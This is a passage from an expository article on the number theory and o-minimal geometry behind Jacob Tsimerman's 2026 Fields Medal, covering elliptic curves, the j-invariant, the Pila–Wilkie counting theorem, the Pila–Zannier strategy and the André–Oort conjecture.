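# The mathematical research behind Jacob Tsimerman's 2026 Fields Medal

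## The award and the mathematics it presupposes

Jacob Tsimerman is a Canadian mathematician at the University of Toronto. His work combines number theory, the study of whole numbers and the equations between them, with algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define. On 23 July 2026 he received a Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The International Mathematical Union awards the medal every four years to two to four mathematicians under 40. The other winners in 2026 were Yu Deng, John Pardon and Hong Wang (Duong and Sumner, 2026, *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians*).

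The International Mathematical Union, in the short citation on its *Fields Medals 2026* page, honours Tsimerman for his part in turning o-minimality into "a fundamental method" for arithmetic and complex algebraic geometry. O-minimality is a branch of mathematical logic that singles out sets and functions free of infinite oscillation. The Union also credits him with a role in proving several conjectures, including Griffiths' conjecture and the André–Oort conjecture for Siegel modular varieties. Griffiths' conjecture states that the images of certain analytic maps, called period maps, are algebraic. The André–Oort conjecture concerns which subvarieties can contain a dense set of highly symmetric points. Duong and Sumner quote a different wording of the citation that does not mention André–Oort.

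Hygema, in *A Notre Dame Connection to a 2026 Fields Medal*, quotes the passage on Griffiths' conjecture from the Union's longer citation. The Union credits Ya'acov Peterzil and Sergei Starchenko with beginning the o-minimal theory of complex geometry, and Tsimerman, Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe with extending it. It credits earlier work by Bakker, Bruno Klingler and Tsimerman with bringing period maps within the theory's range. Jonathan Pila of Oxford, who proved several of the theorems with Tsimerman, wrote the account of the mathematics for the congress volume. Pila (2026), in *On the work of Jacob Tsimerman*, notes that the 2021 proof of André–Oort in full generality is formally not part of the cited work.

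Tsimerman was born in Kazan in 1988 and moved with his family to Israel and then to Toronto. He won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2003 and again, with a perfect score, in 2004. He completed a degree at the University of Toronto in two years and in 2006 went to Princeton, where Peter Sarnak supervised his doctorate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, Sarnak gave him hard problems, including André–Oort, so that he would learn where the difficulties lay. In 2010 Sarnak invited Pila to Princeton to explain a new method, which turned out to need the kind of estimate Tsimerman was working on. Tsimerman finished his doctorate in 2011, was a Junior Fellow at Harvard from 2011 to 2014 (Harvard Society of Fellows, *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal*, 2026), and then took a post at Toronto. At the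 2026 congress he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety.

### Lattices, elliptic curves and the j-invariant

Two complex numbers ω₁ and ω₂ that do not lie on one line through the origin generate a lattice Λ in the complex plane, the grid of all combinations mω₁ + nω₂ with m and n integers. Two complex numbers are treated as the same if they differ by an element of Λ. Every complex number is then the same as one in the parallelogram spanned by ω₁ and ω₂, and each point on an edge of the parallelogram is the same as the matching point on the opposite edge. Gluing opposite edges together gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut, written C/Λ. Addition of complex numbers carries over to the torus and makes it a group.

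No polynomial has appeared yet. It comes from a function that Karl Weierstrass studied in the nineteenth century,

℘(z) = 1/z² + Σ (1/(z − ω)² − 1/ω²),

where the sum runs over the nonzero lattice points ω. This function takes the same value at z and at z + ω for every ω in Λ, so it is a function on the torus. Together with its derivative it satisfies

℘′² = 4℘³ − g₂℘ − g₃, with g₂ = 60 Σ 1/ω⁴ and g₃ = 140 Σ 1/ω⁶.

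The map z ↦ (℘(z), ℘′(z)) therefore takes the torus onto the curve y² = 4x³ − g₂x − g₃ together with a point at infinity, which is the image of z = 0. This is an elliptic curve, and every elliptic curve over the complex numbers arises from a lattice in this way.

Rotating or rescaling a lattice changes the coefficients of the equation but gives an isomorphic curve. One may therefore divide by ω₁ and work with lattices of the form Z + Zτ, where Z denotes the whole numbers and τ = ω₂/ω₁. After exchanging the two generators if necessary, τ has positive imaginary part, so it lies in the upper half-plane H. A lattice has many pairs of generators, though, and changing the pair replaces τ by

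(aτ + b)/(cτ + d), with a, b, c, d whole numbers and ad − bc = 1.

These substitutions form the group SL₂(Z). The moves τ → τ + 1 and τ → −1/τ are enough to bring any τ into the region where the real part lies between −1/2 and 1/2 and the absolute value is at least 1. This region, called the standard fundamental domain, contains a representative of every elliptic curve, with repetitions only along its edge. The quotient SL₂(Z)\H, which is the half-plane with equivalent values of τ identified, is the moduli space of elliptic curves, meaning that each point represents one elliptic curve up to isomorphism.

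To put a coordinate on the quotient one needs a quantity that depends on the lattice but not on its scale. Multiplying the lattice by a number λ multiplies g₂ by λ⁻⁴ and g₃ by λ⁻⁶, so g₂³ and g₃² both change by the factor λ⁻¹², and the ratio

j = 1728 g₂³ / (g₂³ − 27g₃²)

stays put. This is the j-invariant. Two complex elliptic curves are isomorphic exactly when their j-invariants agree, and every complex number is the j-invariant of some curve. The function j(τ) thus identifies the quotient of the half-plane with the ordinary complex line. That line, in its role as a moduli space, is A₁, the first of the spaces A_g.

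### Complex multiplication

Multiplying a lattice by a whole number sends it into itself, so every elliptic curve has the corresponding maps to itself: doubling a point, tripling it, and so on. Most have no others. Suppose some other number α also sends Λ = Z + Zτ into itself. Then α·1 = a + bτ with b ≠ 0, and ατ = c + dτ for whole numbers a, b, c, d. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

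bτ² + (a − d)τ − c = 0,

so τ solves a quadratic equation with whole-number coefficients. Conversely, any such τ in the upper half-plane produces extra multipliers. Elliptic curves of this kind have complex multiplication, or CM, and their j-invariants are the special points of A₁. The discriminant of the quadratic equation, after division by any common factor, measures how complicated the curve's ring of multipliers is.

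The square lattice, τ = i, is the easiest case. A quarter turn maps it to itself, so replacing every ω by iω in the sum for g₃ only reorders the terms and leaves the sum unchanged. The same replacement multiplies each term 1/ω⁶ by i⁻⁶ = −1, so g₃ = −g₃. Hence g₃ = 0, and the formula for j gives j(i) = 1728. On the curve y² = 4x³ − g₂x, the quarter turn is the map (x, y) → (−x, iy). The hexagonal lattice, τ = ρ = e^(2πi/3), is mapped to itself by a third of a full turn, which is multiplication by ρ. Since ρ⁻⁴ is not 1, the same argument applied to g₂ gives g₂ = 0 and j = 0. The discriminant is −4 for the square lattice and −3 for the hexagonal one.

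Both values are whole numbers, which is striking for a ratio of infinite sums. Discriminants of larger absolute value can also give whole numbers. For τ = (1 + √−163)/2, with discriminant −163, the j-invariant is −640320³. For τ = √−5, with discriminant −20, it is 632000 + 282880√5, which is algebraic (a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients) but not a whole number.

The symmetries of the algebraic numbers are the rearrangements of them that preserve addition and multiplication, and the Galois orbit of an algebraic number is the set of numbers to which these symmetries send it. The orbit of 632000 + 282880√5 consists of that number and 632000 − 282880√5, because every symmetry either fixes √5 or exchanges it with −√5. The second number is also a special point, since it is the j-invariant of the lattice with τ = (1 + √−5)/2, which again has discriminant −20. Pila recalls the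 classical theorem that all the elliptic curves with a given ring of complex multiplications form a single Galois orbit. The size of the orbit is the class number of the ring, which is the number of lattices, up to scaling, that have exactly this ring of multipliers. It is 2 for discriminant −20 and 1 for discriminant −163. Orbits are useful because an equation with rational coefficients that holds at one special point also holds at every other point in its orbit, so one solution in a large orbit gives many more.

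Heights measure a different kind of complexity. The height of a fraction in lowest terms is the larger of its numerator and denominator, ignoring signs. So 1/2 has height 2, while 5001/10000, which is almost the same number, has height 10000. Only finitely many fractions have height below any given bound. The height of an algebraic number of degree d is defined using its minimal polynomial, written with whole-number coefficients that have no common factor. It is the d-th root of the product of the leading coefficient's absolute value and the absolute values of all roots whose absolute value exceeds 1. The number τ = (1 + √−163)/2 satisfies τ² − τ + 41 = 0 and has height √41, about 6.4. Its j-invariant has height 640320³, about 2.6 × 10¹⁷. The same elliptic curve is therefore represented by a point of small height in the half-plane and a point of very large height in the moduli space. Pila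 points out that the heights of special points on A₁ have no upper bound, whereas roots of unity all have height 1.

### Abelian varieties and Shimura varieties

An abelian variety generalizes an elliptic curve to higher dimensions. It is a projective algebraic variety whose points form a group. In *Transcending Algebraic Geometry*, a companion to Pila's essay, Carlos Simpson (2026) bases his exposition on two ways to describe an abelian variety, which he calls the Lie group viewpoint and the algebraic geometry viewpoint. In the Lie group viewpoint, an abelian variety of dimension g is the space C^g of g-tuples of complex numbers divided by a lattice with 2g generators. In the algebraic geometry viewpoint, it is defined by a set of polynomial equations.

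In dimension one every lattice gives an algebraic curve, but in higher dimensions most lattices give a torus that polynomial equations cannot define. Polynomial equations can define the torus only if its lattice carries a polarisation, which is an integer-valued pairing between lattice vectors that satisfies a positivity condition. Theta functions, which are explicit infinite series, then embed the torus in projective space. If the pairing has determinant 1, the polarisation is called principal. In suitable coordinates, a principally polarised abelian variety of dimension g corresponds to a symmetric g × g complex matrix τ with positive definite imaginary part. These matrices form the Siegel upper half-space H_g. For g = 1, τ is a single complex number with positive imaginary part, so H₁ is the upper half-plane.

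Changing the generators of the lattice now replaces τ by (Aτ + B)(Cτ + D)⁻¹, where A, B, C and D are the g × g blocks of a matrix in the symplectic group Sp(2g, Z), which consists of the whole-number matrices that preserve the pairing. Dividing H_g by this group gives A_g, the moduli space of principally polarised abelian varieties of dimension g, also known as the Siegel modular variety. A symmetric g × g matrix has g(g + 1)/2 independent entries, so A₁ has dimension 1, A₂ has dimension 3 and A₃ has dimension 6. Such a quotient is not obviously an algebraic variety. Simpson credits the proof that it is one to Satake and to Baily and Borel, who added points at infinity to the quotient and showed that the result is a projective variety defined by equations with rational coefficients.

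Special points generalise to A_g, where a point is special if its abelian variety has complex multiplication. When the abelian variety does not break up into smaller ones, Pila explains, this means that its ring of maps to itself generates a number field of degree 2g, the largest degree possible. The curve y² = x⁵ + 1 gives an example in dimension two. Multiplying x by a fifth root of unity preserves the equation, and this symmetry passes to the curve's Jacobian, an abelian surface built from the curve's integrals. Fifth roots of unity generate a field of degree 4, so the Jacobian is a special point of A₂.

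A_g has only countably many special points, but they come arbitrarily close to every point of A_g. Their Galois orbits are harder to handle than in dimension one because, as Pila writes, an orbit now corresponds to the image of a map between class groups, and that image could in principle be much smaller than the groups. In his dissertation, Tsimerman set out to prove a lower bound on the size of these orbits. It also helps to have a height that measures the abelian variety itself as well as one that measures its coordinates in A_g, and Gerd Faltings defined such a height.

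Shimura varieties generalize the construction of A_g as the quotient of H_g by Sp(2g, Z). H_g is replaced by a Hermitian symmetric space, such as the unit ball in C^n. This is a complex space with so many symmetries that all its points look alike and each is the centre of a reflection. Sp(2g, Z) is replaced by another arithmetic group, roughly a group of whole-number matrices. The quotient is again an algebraic variety with a dense set of special points, those with as much symmetry as possible. It may also contain smaller Shimura varieties. For instance, the products of two elliptic curves form a surface in A₂, which is three-dimensional. This surface is a special subvariety, and so are the components of its translates by Hecke correspondences, many-valued maps that link each abelian variety to others that differ from it by a finite group.

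Each point of A_g represents an abelian variety, so mathematicians can study these points using everything known about abelian varieties. They cannot do this for Shimura varieties in general, because the points need not represent abelian varieties. As Pila notes, nobody knows whether the points in these other cases represent algebraic varieties of any other kind.

### Algebraic spaces and transcendental maps

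Polynomial equations and inequalities describe the half-plane H, and A₁ is simply a line. The map j between them is another matter. It is analytic, with the expansion

j(τ) = 1/q + 744 + 196884q + …, where q = e^(2πiτ),

but no polynomial relation ties j(τ) to τ. Suppose there were a nonzero polynomial P with P(τ, j(τ)) = 0 for every τ, and fix a value c of j. The numbers τ, τ + 1, τ + 2 and so on all have the same j-invariant c, so P(x, c), as a polynomial in x, has infinitely many roots and must be zero. Since c was arbitrary, P itself is zero, a contradiction. Simpson illustrates the same behaviour with the exponential function, which along the imaginary axis is cos t + i sin t and oscillates for ever.

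One would then expect an algebraic τ to have a transcendental j-invariant, and it almost always does. Theodor Schneider proved in 1937 that if τ and j(τ) are both algebraic, then τ is quadratic, so the elliptic curve has complex multiplication. The special points of the moduli space are therefore the points where τ and j(τ) are both algebraic. The larger theorems address the corresponding question for curves, surfaces and higher-dimensional subvarieties, where mathematicians likewise hope to show that when a transcendental map takes one algebraic object to another, there is a geometric reason.

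A period map sends each member of a family of varieties to its Hodge structure, which records how the variety's integrals relate to its topology. For abelian varieties, the target is A_g, which is algebraic. Pila stresses that in general the target has no algebraic structure, so even proving that the image is algebraic requires methods from outside algebraic geometry.

Restricting j to the fundamental domain, where each elliptic curve occurs essentially once, removes its infinite repetition and allows o-minimality to be applied. Thomas (2026), in *The Fields Medals 2026*, quotes Tsimerman on the need for a world of functions that is "rich enough to give you the certain specific functions you want" but still tame. Pila sorts Tsimerman's contributions to this programme into four kinds: the arithmetic of special points, transcendence theorems for functions, proofs that particular geometric maps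 are tame, and a general theory for recognising tame analytic objects as algebraic. The table below also includes later work on compactifications and a result on counting number fields. Its details come from Pila's bibliography, except those for the number-field paper, which come from Quanta Magazine.

| Result | Co-authors | Year and journal |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bounds for Galois orbits of special points, unconditional for g ≤ 6 | none | 2012, *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* |
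| André–Oort for A₂ | Jonathan Pila | 2013, *Compositio Mathematica* |
| Ax–Lindemann theorem for A_g | Jonathan Pila | 2014, *Annals of Mathematics* |
| André–Oort for A_g | none | 2018, *Annals of Mathematics* |
| Ax–Schanuel theorem for Shimura varieties | Ngaiming Mok, Jonathan Pila | 2019, *Annals of Mathematics* |
| Ax–Schanuel theorem for variations of Hodge structure | Benjamin Bakker | 2019, *Inventiones mathematicae* |
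| Tameness of period maps and algebraicity of Hodge loci | Benjamin Bakker, Bruno Klingler | 2020, *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* |
| André–Oort for all Shimura varieties | Jonathan Pila, Ananth Shankar; appendix by Hélène Esnault and Michael Groechenig | 2021, preprint |
| Griffiths' conjecture | Benjamin Bakker, Yohan Brunebarbe | 2023, *Inventiones mathematicae* (proved in 2018) |
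| Linear Shafarevich conjecture for quasi-projective varieties | Benjamin Bakker, Yohan Brunebarbe | 2024, preprint |
| Geometric André–Grothendieck period conjecture | Benjamin Bakker | 2025, *Forum of Mathematics, Sigma* |
| Toroidal completion of period maps | Haohua Deng | 2025, preprint |
| Baily–Borel compactification of period images | Benjamin Bakker, Stefano Filipazzi, Mirko Mauri | 2025, preprint |
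| Secondary main terms in the count of quartic fields | Arul Shankar | 2025, preprint |

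## O-minimality and the counting of rational points

The function j becomes tame when restricted to the fundamental domain, and logicians make this tameness precise with the notion of an o-minimal structure. Two theorems about such structures underlie most of Tsimerman's work. One bounds the number of rational points on a transcendental set, and the other implies that certain analytic sets are algebraic.

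### Tame sets

A semialgebraic set is a subset of Rⁿ that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe, or a finite union of such subsets. O-minimal structures enlarge this class. Pila and Wilkie (2006), in *The rational points of a definable set*, define a structure over the real numbers as a choice, for each n, of a collection of subsets of Rⁿ, the definable sets, with four properties:

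1. Unions, intersections and complements of definable sets in Rⁿ are definable.
2. Every semialgebraic set is definable.
3. The product of two definable sets is definable.
4. The projection of a definable set onto its first few coordinates is definable.

The structure is o-minimal if, in addition, every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and intervals. The "o" stands for order, since points and intervals are the sets one can describe with the relation < alone. A function is definable if its graph is. Projection corresponds to "there exists", so the four properties allow any description that combines definable sets with "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for all".

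The sine function fails the final condition. If its graph were definable, the graph's intersection with the horizontal axis would be too. Projecting that intersection to the line gives the multiples of π, an infinite set that contains no interval. Dividing by π would then give the integers, and Pila notes that this makes the structure undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell its true statements from its false ones.

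The objection does not apply on a bounded interval, where the graph of sine meets the axis only finitely many times (1,001 times from 0 to 1000π, for example). A restricted analytic function is a function on a closed box in Rⁿ that extends to an analytic function on a slightly larger box. Requiring this extension excludes functions such as sin(1/x), which is analytic for 0 < x ≤ 1 but crosses the axis infinitely often near 0 and has no analytic extension past that point.

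O-minimality grew out of a question of Alfred Tarski, who had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the addition, multiplication and order of real numbers. He asked whether such an algorithm still exists when the exponential function is included. While working on this question in the early 1980s, Lou van den Dries identified the finiteness condition on subsets of the line. Anand Pillay and Charles Steinhorn studied the condition in general and named o-minimal structures. With Julia Knight, they proved that every definable set is a finite union of cells, which are continuous copies of open boxes of various dimensions. This result is called the cell decomposition theorem.

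It is hard to prove that particular functions generate an o-minimal structure. Van den Dries observed that a 1968 theorem of Gabrielov implies this for restricted analytic functions. Alex Wilkie used a finiteness theorem of Khovanskii to prove it for the real exponential function on the whole line. Van den Dries and Chris Miller then showed that both kinds of function together generate an o-minimal structure, written R_an,exp. According to Pila, this structure has been large enough for every application to Shimura varieties and Hodge theory so far. No o-minimal structure contains all the others, because some pairs cannot be combined without losing the finiteness condition.

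The j-function on the fundamental domain shows why both kinds of function are needed. Write τ = x + iy, with x between −1/2 and 1/2 and y at least √3/2. Then

q = e^(2πiτ) = e^(−2πy)(cos 2πx + i sin 2πx),

which involves the real exponential and the values of sine and cosine on a bounded interval. The absolute value of q is at most e^(−π√3), about 0.0043. The expansion of j is 1/q plus a power series that converges for |q| < 1, and on this small disc the power series is a restricted analytic function. Hence j is definable on the fundamental domain, as Peterzil and Starchenko observed.

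Cell decomposition also works uniformly in families. In any definable family, one number bounds the size of all the finite sets. For example, the zeros of a + bx + ce^x form a definable family as a, b and c vary, and every finite set in this family has at most two elements. The proof of the counting theorem relies on this uniformity.

### The Pila–Wilkie theorem

The height of a point with rational coordinates is the largest of the heights of its coordinates. Let N(X, T) be the number of rational points on a set X with height at most T. The rational points on the graph of y = 2^x are the points (k, 2^k) with k an integer, since 2 raised to a non-integer rational power is irrational. Such a point has height 2^|k|, so N(X, T) = 2⌊log₂T⌋ + 1 for this graph, where ⌊ ⌋ denotes rounding down. This gives only 39 points when T is one million. The parabola y = x² has about 1.2 million for the same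 T, because every fraction of height at most 1000 gives one.

The parabola is semialgebraic and the graph of 2^x is not. In higher dimensions a single set can show both kinds of behaviour. No polynomial equation describes the surface z = x^y, with x and y between 1 and 2, but its slice at y = 3/2 is a piece of the curve z² = x³. That slice contains points (p²/q², 3/2, p³/q³), whose number up to height T grows like T^(2/3). A small bound on the number of rational points can hold only after such curves have gone. Pila and Wilkie define the algebraic part X^alg of a set X as the union of all connected semialgebraic subsets of X of positive dimension. They proved that if X is definable in an o-minimal structure, then for every ε > 0 there is a constant C(X, ε) such that

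N(X − X^alg, T) ≤ C(X, ε) T^ε for all T ≥ 1.

The graph of 2^x has no algebraic part, since a semialgebraic arc in it would make 2^x an algebraic function. The theorem therefore covers the whole graph, and the true count, roughly 2 log₂T, is smaller than any fixed positive power of T once T is large. The count still tends to infinity, so the theorem cannot be strengthened to a statement of finiteness. The algebraic part of the parabola is the whole curve, so the theorem gives no information about it. Bhardwaj and van den Dries (2020) prove in *On the Pila-Wilkie theorem* that the algebraic part of the surface z = x^y is the union of the curves on which y is rational. Removing these curves removes every rational point on the surface. By a sharper version of the theorem, for a given ε, removing only finitely many of them is enough to bring the count below a constant times T^ε.

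Definability is essential. Simpson gives the example of the graph of sin(πx), which has no algebraic part but is not definable in any o-minimal structure. The graph contains the point (k, 0) for every integer k, so it has at least 2T + 1 rational points of height at most T for every positive integer T.

The method of proof comes from earlier work of Enrico Bombieri and Pila on curves, which answered questions that Sarnak had met in a topological problem. Take the graph of a function f that is analytic on a neighbourhood of the interval [0, 1] and satisfies no polynomial equation. Fix a degree e. There are D = (e + 1)(e + 2)/2 monomials xⁱyʲ of degree at most e. Choose D rational points on the graph, of height at most T, above an interval of length r, and form the D × D matrix whose rows list the values of the monomials at these points. Two estimates for its determinant compete:

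- The determinant is a fraction with denominator at most T^(2eD), so it is either zero or at least T^(−2eD) in absolute value.
- The rows are the values of smooth functions at nearby points and hence almost dependent. A mean value theorem of H. A. Schwarz bounds the determinant by a constant times r^(D(D−1)/2).

If r is a small enough multiple of T^(−8/(e+3)), the second estimate falls below the first, and the determinant must be zero. Since this holds for every choice of D points above the interval, linear algebra gives a single curve of degree at most e that passes through all the rational points of height at most T above that interval. About T^(8/(e+3)) such intervals cover [0, 1]. Since f is not algebraic, each curve of degree at most e meets the graph in finitely many points, and by uniformity their number is bounded in terms of f and e alone. Choosing e so large that 8/(e+3) < ε completes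 the proof.

For a set X of higher dimension, Pila and Wilkie first cover X by finitely many smooth images of cubes with bounded derivatives. This covering result extends a theorem of Yomdin and Gromov from semialgebraic sets to o-minimal structures. They then use the determinant argument to show that the rational points lie on few hypersurfaces. Each hypersurface intersects X in a set of smaller dimension, so they can apply the theorem again to that intersection. The constants must not depend on the hypersurface, so they carry out the induction for whole definable families.

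Pila later proved the same bound for points whose coordinates are algebraic numbers of degree at most d, with a constant that also depends on d. This version applies to the quadratic numbers τ that give elliptic curves with complex multiplication. Pila and Wilkie cite analytic functions on [0, 1] whose graphs have too many rational points to be bounded by any power of log T, so the bound is close to the best possible in a general o-minimal structure. For sets defined with the real exponential alone, they conjectured a bound by a power of log T, which Binyamini, Novikov and Zak have since proved.

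### Definable analytic sets

Chow's theorem, from 1949, states that every closed analytic subset of projective space is algebraic. The theorem fails in C², which is not compact. For example, the graph of w = e^z is a closed analytic subset of C², but it meets the line w = 1 at z = 2πik for every integer k. It is therefore not algebraic, since an algebraic curve either contains a line or meets it in finitely many points. Peterzil and Starchenko showed that definability can replace compactness. They proved that a closed analytic subset of a complex algebraic variety is algebraic if it is definable in an o-minimal structure, where C is treated as R² by taking real and imaginary parts as coordinates.

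The graph of w = e^z meets the line w = 1 in infinitely many isolated points, so it is not definable and is not a counterexample. Restricting z to the strip 0 < Im z < 1 makes the graph definable, but the restricted graph is not closed in C² because its edges are missing.

Peterzil and Starchenko gave two proofs, the first using model theory. Brosnan (2021) gave a much shorter one in *Volumes of definable sets in o-minimal expansions and affine GAGA theorems*, combining Nguyen and Valette's volume estimate for definable sets with a theorem of Stoll. By Stoll's theorem, a closed analytic curve in C² is algebraic exactly when its area inside the ball of radius r is at most a constant times r². The area of a complex curve equals the total area of its projections to the z-line and the w-line, counted with multiplicity. If the curve is definable, uniform finiteness bounds the multiplicity, apart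 from points that contribute no area, and each projection lies in a disc of area πr². The total area is therefore at most a constant times r², so the curve is algebraic. On the graph of e^z, by contrast, a typical w has about r/π logarithms of absolute value less than r, so the area grows like r³.

Whether a closed analytic set in Cⁿ is algebraic depends on how it behaves far from the origin. In *Metric-geometric Chow theorem*, Sampaio (2026) uses the tangent cone at infinity, which describes the directions in which a set goes off to infinity, instead of definability. A closed analytic set of pure dimension d is algebraic exactly when this cone has zero (2d + 1)-dimensional measure. For the graph of e^z, where d = 1, the cone contains every point (iy, w) with y real and w complex, so it has dimension three and the graph is not algebraic. O-minimal GAGA, an extension of the Peterzil–Starchenko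 theorem, led to the proof of Griffiths' conjecture.

### The Pila–Zannier strategy

Around 1960 Serge Lang asked which plane curves contain infinitely many points with both coordinates roots of unity. The curve xy = 1 does, but the line x + y = 1 contains only two such points, with x = e^(πi/3) and x = e^(−πi/3). According to Pila's *Point-counting and applications* (2023), Ihara, Serre and Tate proved that the only irreducible curves with infinitely many such points are those of the form xⁿyᵐ = η, where η is a root of unity and the whole numbers n and m are not both zero.

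Roots of unity are the torsion points, or points of finite order, of the multiplicative group of complex numbers. Yuri Manin and David Mumford independently posed the corresponding problem for curves in abelian varieties, and Michel Raynaud solved it in 1983. He proved that an irreducible curve X in an abelian surface A contains infinitely many torsion points only if X is a translate of an elliptic curve by a torsion point. The converse holds because an elliptic curve has N² points whose order divides N, for every positive integer N.

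Pila and Zannier (2008) gave a new proof of the Manin-Mumford conjecture in *Rational points in periodic analytic sets and the Manin-Mumford conjecture*. In *A proof of the André-Oort conjecture via mathematical logic*, Scanlon (2011) credits Umberto Zannier with the strategy, which combines the Pila–Wilkie upper bound with a lower bound from Galois theory. The strategy's four ingredients are definability, counting, large Galois orbits and functional transcendence.

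Suppose that equations with coefficients in a number field K define both A and X; the case of arbitrary complex coefficients follows from this one. Write A as C²/Λ, where the lattice Λ has generators λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, λ₄. Every point of C² has the form r₁λ₁ + r₂λ₂ + r₃λ₃ + r₄λ₄ with real coordinates rᵢ, and changing them by whole numbers does not change the corresponding point of A. Each point of A therefore corresponds to exactly one point of the cube [0, 1)⁴. A torsion point of order N corresponds to a rational point whose coordinates have least common denominator N, so this rational point has height at most N.

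The first step is to show that a part of the preimage Z of X in C² is definable. Z repeats under translation by Λ, so the argument uses only Z₀, the part of Z in the cube. The map from C² to A is analytic, so finitely many restricted analytic functions define Z₀. Z₀ is therefore a definable surface in a four-dimensional real space, and its rational points correspond to the torsion points of X.

Suppose for now that Z₀ has no algebraic part. Then, for each ε > 0, the Pila–Wilkie theorem gives a constant C such that X contains at most CN^ε torsion points of order N.

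Large Galois orbits supply the opposite bound. Suppose X contains a torsion point P of order N. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers that fix K preserve the equations of X and the group law of A. They therefore send P to other points of X, again of order N. David Masser proved in 1984 that a torsion point of order N on A generates a field of degree at least a constant times N^δ, where δ > 0 depends only on the dimension of A. So X contains at least cN^δ torsion points of order N, for some c > 0 that does not depend on P. Taking ε = δ/2 and comparing the two bounds gives

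cN^δ ≤ CN^(δ/2), and hence N ≤ (C/c)^(2/δ).

The orders of the torsion points on X are therefore bounded. Since A has only N⁴ points of order dividing N, the curve X contains finitely many torsion points.

Functional transcendence, the study of algebraic relations between transcendental functions, deals with the remaining case, in which Z₀ contains a semialgebraic arc. Along the arc the two complex coordinates of C² satisfy a polynomial equation, and analytic continuation shows that Z contains an entire complex algebraic curve S. Far from the origin, S runs almost parallel to some complex line. Some nonzero lattice vector λ lies very close to that line, and S contains points spaced approximately λ apart. Subtracting λ from the first point, 2λ from the second, and so on gives points that remain in Z, because Z is periodic, and stay within a ball of fixed size. These shifted points also lie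 on an algebraic curve whose degree is bounded independently of λ and the points chosen. By Gabrielov's theorem, an algebraic curve of bounded degree that meets Z in enough points of such a ball must lie entirely in Z.

From this Pila and Zannier deduce that Z contains every translate of S by a complex multiple of λ. Since Z has complex dimension one, these translates cannot sweep out a surface, so S must be a line in the direction of λ. The image of this line in A lies in X, which is compact and has dimension one, so the image is a translate of an elliptic curve E and is equal to X. If X contains a torsion point P, then X = P + E, as the theorem requires.

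In higher dimensions, X may contain translates of abelian subvarieties without being one itself. Pila and Zannier prove that the algebraic part of Z comes entirely from the translates of positive dimension. The counting argument then shows that only finitely many torsion points lie outside these translates, and induction on the dimension of A handles the points inside them.

The same four ingredients apply to roots of unity. The map z ↦ e^(2πiz) is definable on the strip where the real part of z lies between 0 and 1, and it sends fractions with denominator N to roots of unity whose order divides N. The Galois orbit of a root of unity of order N consists of all roots of unity of that order, and their number exceeds a constant times N^(1−η) for any fixed η > 0. A theorem of James Ax from 1971 describes the algebraic part.

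For special points on a Shimura variety, the discriminant replaces the order N. The preimages of these points have algebraic coordinates of bounded degree, so the extended counting theorem covers them, but their heights are no longer obvious from the construction. Emmanuel Ullmo's list of requirements, which Pila reproduces, therefore includes a proof that these heights are at most a constant times a power of the discriminant. The functional transcendence step requires a new theorem of Ax–Lindemann type for the map from the symmetric space to the Shimura variety. The Galois orbit step requires a lower bound on the size of the orbits by a positive power of the discriminant.

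## The André–Oort conjecture for moduli of abelian varieties

Special points on a Shimura variety behave much like torsion points on an abelian variety, and the André–Oort conjecture is the counterpart of Raynaud's theorem for them. A set of points on an irreducible variety V is Zariski-dense if no smaller algebraic subvariety of V contains the whole set. On a curve this simply means that the set is infinite. For an irreducible closed subvariety V of a Shimura variety S, the conjecture states:

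V contains a Zariski-dense set of special points if and only if V is a special subvariety.

One direction is easy, because the special points of a special subvariety come arbitrarily close to all its points. The hard part is showing that no other subvariety contains a dense set of special points. *A proof of the André-Oort conjecture for A_g* (Tsimerman, 2015) uses the equivalent statement that V contains only finitely many maximal special subvarieties, which are those not contained in a larger special subvariety inside V. If V is a curve that is not special, its only special subvarieties are special points, so this form implies that V contains only finitely many special points.

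### Pairs of j-invariants

When S has dimension one, V is either a point or the whole of S, so there is nothing to prove. The first nontrivial case is the product A₁ × A₁, a plane whose points (x, y) are pairs of j-invariants. A point is special when both elliptic curves have complex multiplication. The special subvarieties of dimension one, as listed by Pila, are the modular curves and the vertical and horizontal lines whose fixed coordinate is a special point of A₁. A modular curve consists of the pairs of elliptic curves linked by an isogeny of a given degree N with cyclic kernel. An isogeny is a surjective map between abelian varieties that preserves the group law and has a finite kernel, and its degree is the number of points in the kernel.

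The pairs (j(τ), j(2τ)) form the modular curve with N = 2. The lattice Z + 2Zτ has index 2 in Z + Zτ, which gives an isogeny of degree 2. Although j is transcendental, these pairs satisfy a polynomial equation:

x³ + y³ − x²y² + 1488xy(x + y) − 162000(x² + y²) + 40773375xy + 8748000000(x + y) − 157464000000000 = 0.

The curve contains infinitely many special points, because 2τ is quadratic whenever τ is. For example, the square lattice gives (1728, 287496) and the hexagonal lattice gives (0, 54000). Setting x = 0 in the equation leaves (y − 54000)³ = 0, which confirms the second point.

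The line x + y = 1 is not a special subvariety, so it should contain only finitely many special points, and an elementary argument proves this. Among the special points of A₁ with a given discriminant D, exactly one comes from a τ in the fundamental domain with imaginary part √|D|/2. The others come from τ with imaginary part at most √|D|/4. Since j(τ) differs from 1/q by a bounded amount on the fundamental domain, each Galois orbit contains one number of size about e^(π√|D|), and the rest have size at most about e^(π√|D|/2).

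Suppose x + y = 1, where x has discriminant D and the discriminant of y is no larger in absolute value. Some symmetry of the algebraic numbers moves x to the largest member of its orbit, and the new pair still satisfies the equation, so |y| differs from |x| by at most 1. If |D| is large enough, this is possible only when y also has discriminant D and is also the largest member of its orbit. Then y = x, so x = 1/2, which is impossible because |x| is large. Only finitely many discriminants remain, and each has finitely many special points. Lars Kühne later proved that this line contains no special points. The line x + y = 1264000 does contain the pair 632000 ± 282880√5, of discriminant −20.

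### From André and Oort to Pila

Yves André posed the conjecture in 1989 for curves in Shimura varieties, and Frans Oort posed it in 1995 for subvarieties of A_g. In 1998 André proved it for all curves in the plane of pairs of j-invariants. At about the same time, Bas Edixhoven found a different proof that assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He later extended this proof to products of any number of copies of A₁. In the form relevant here, the hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function of every number field have real part 1/2.

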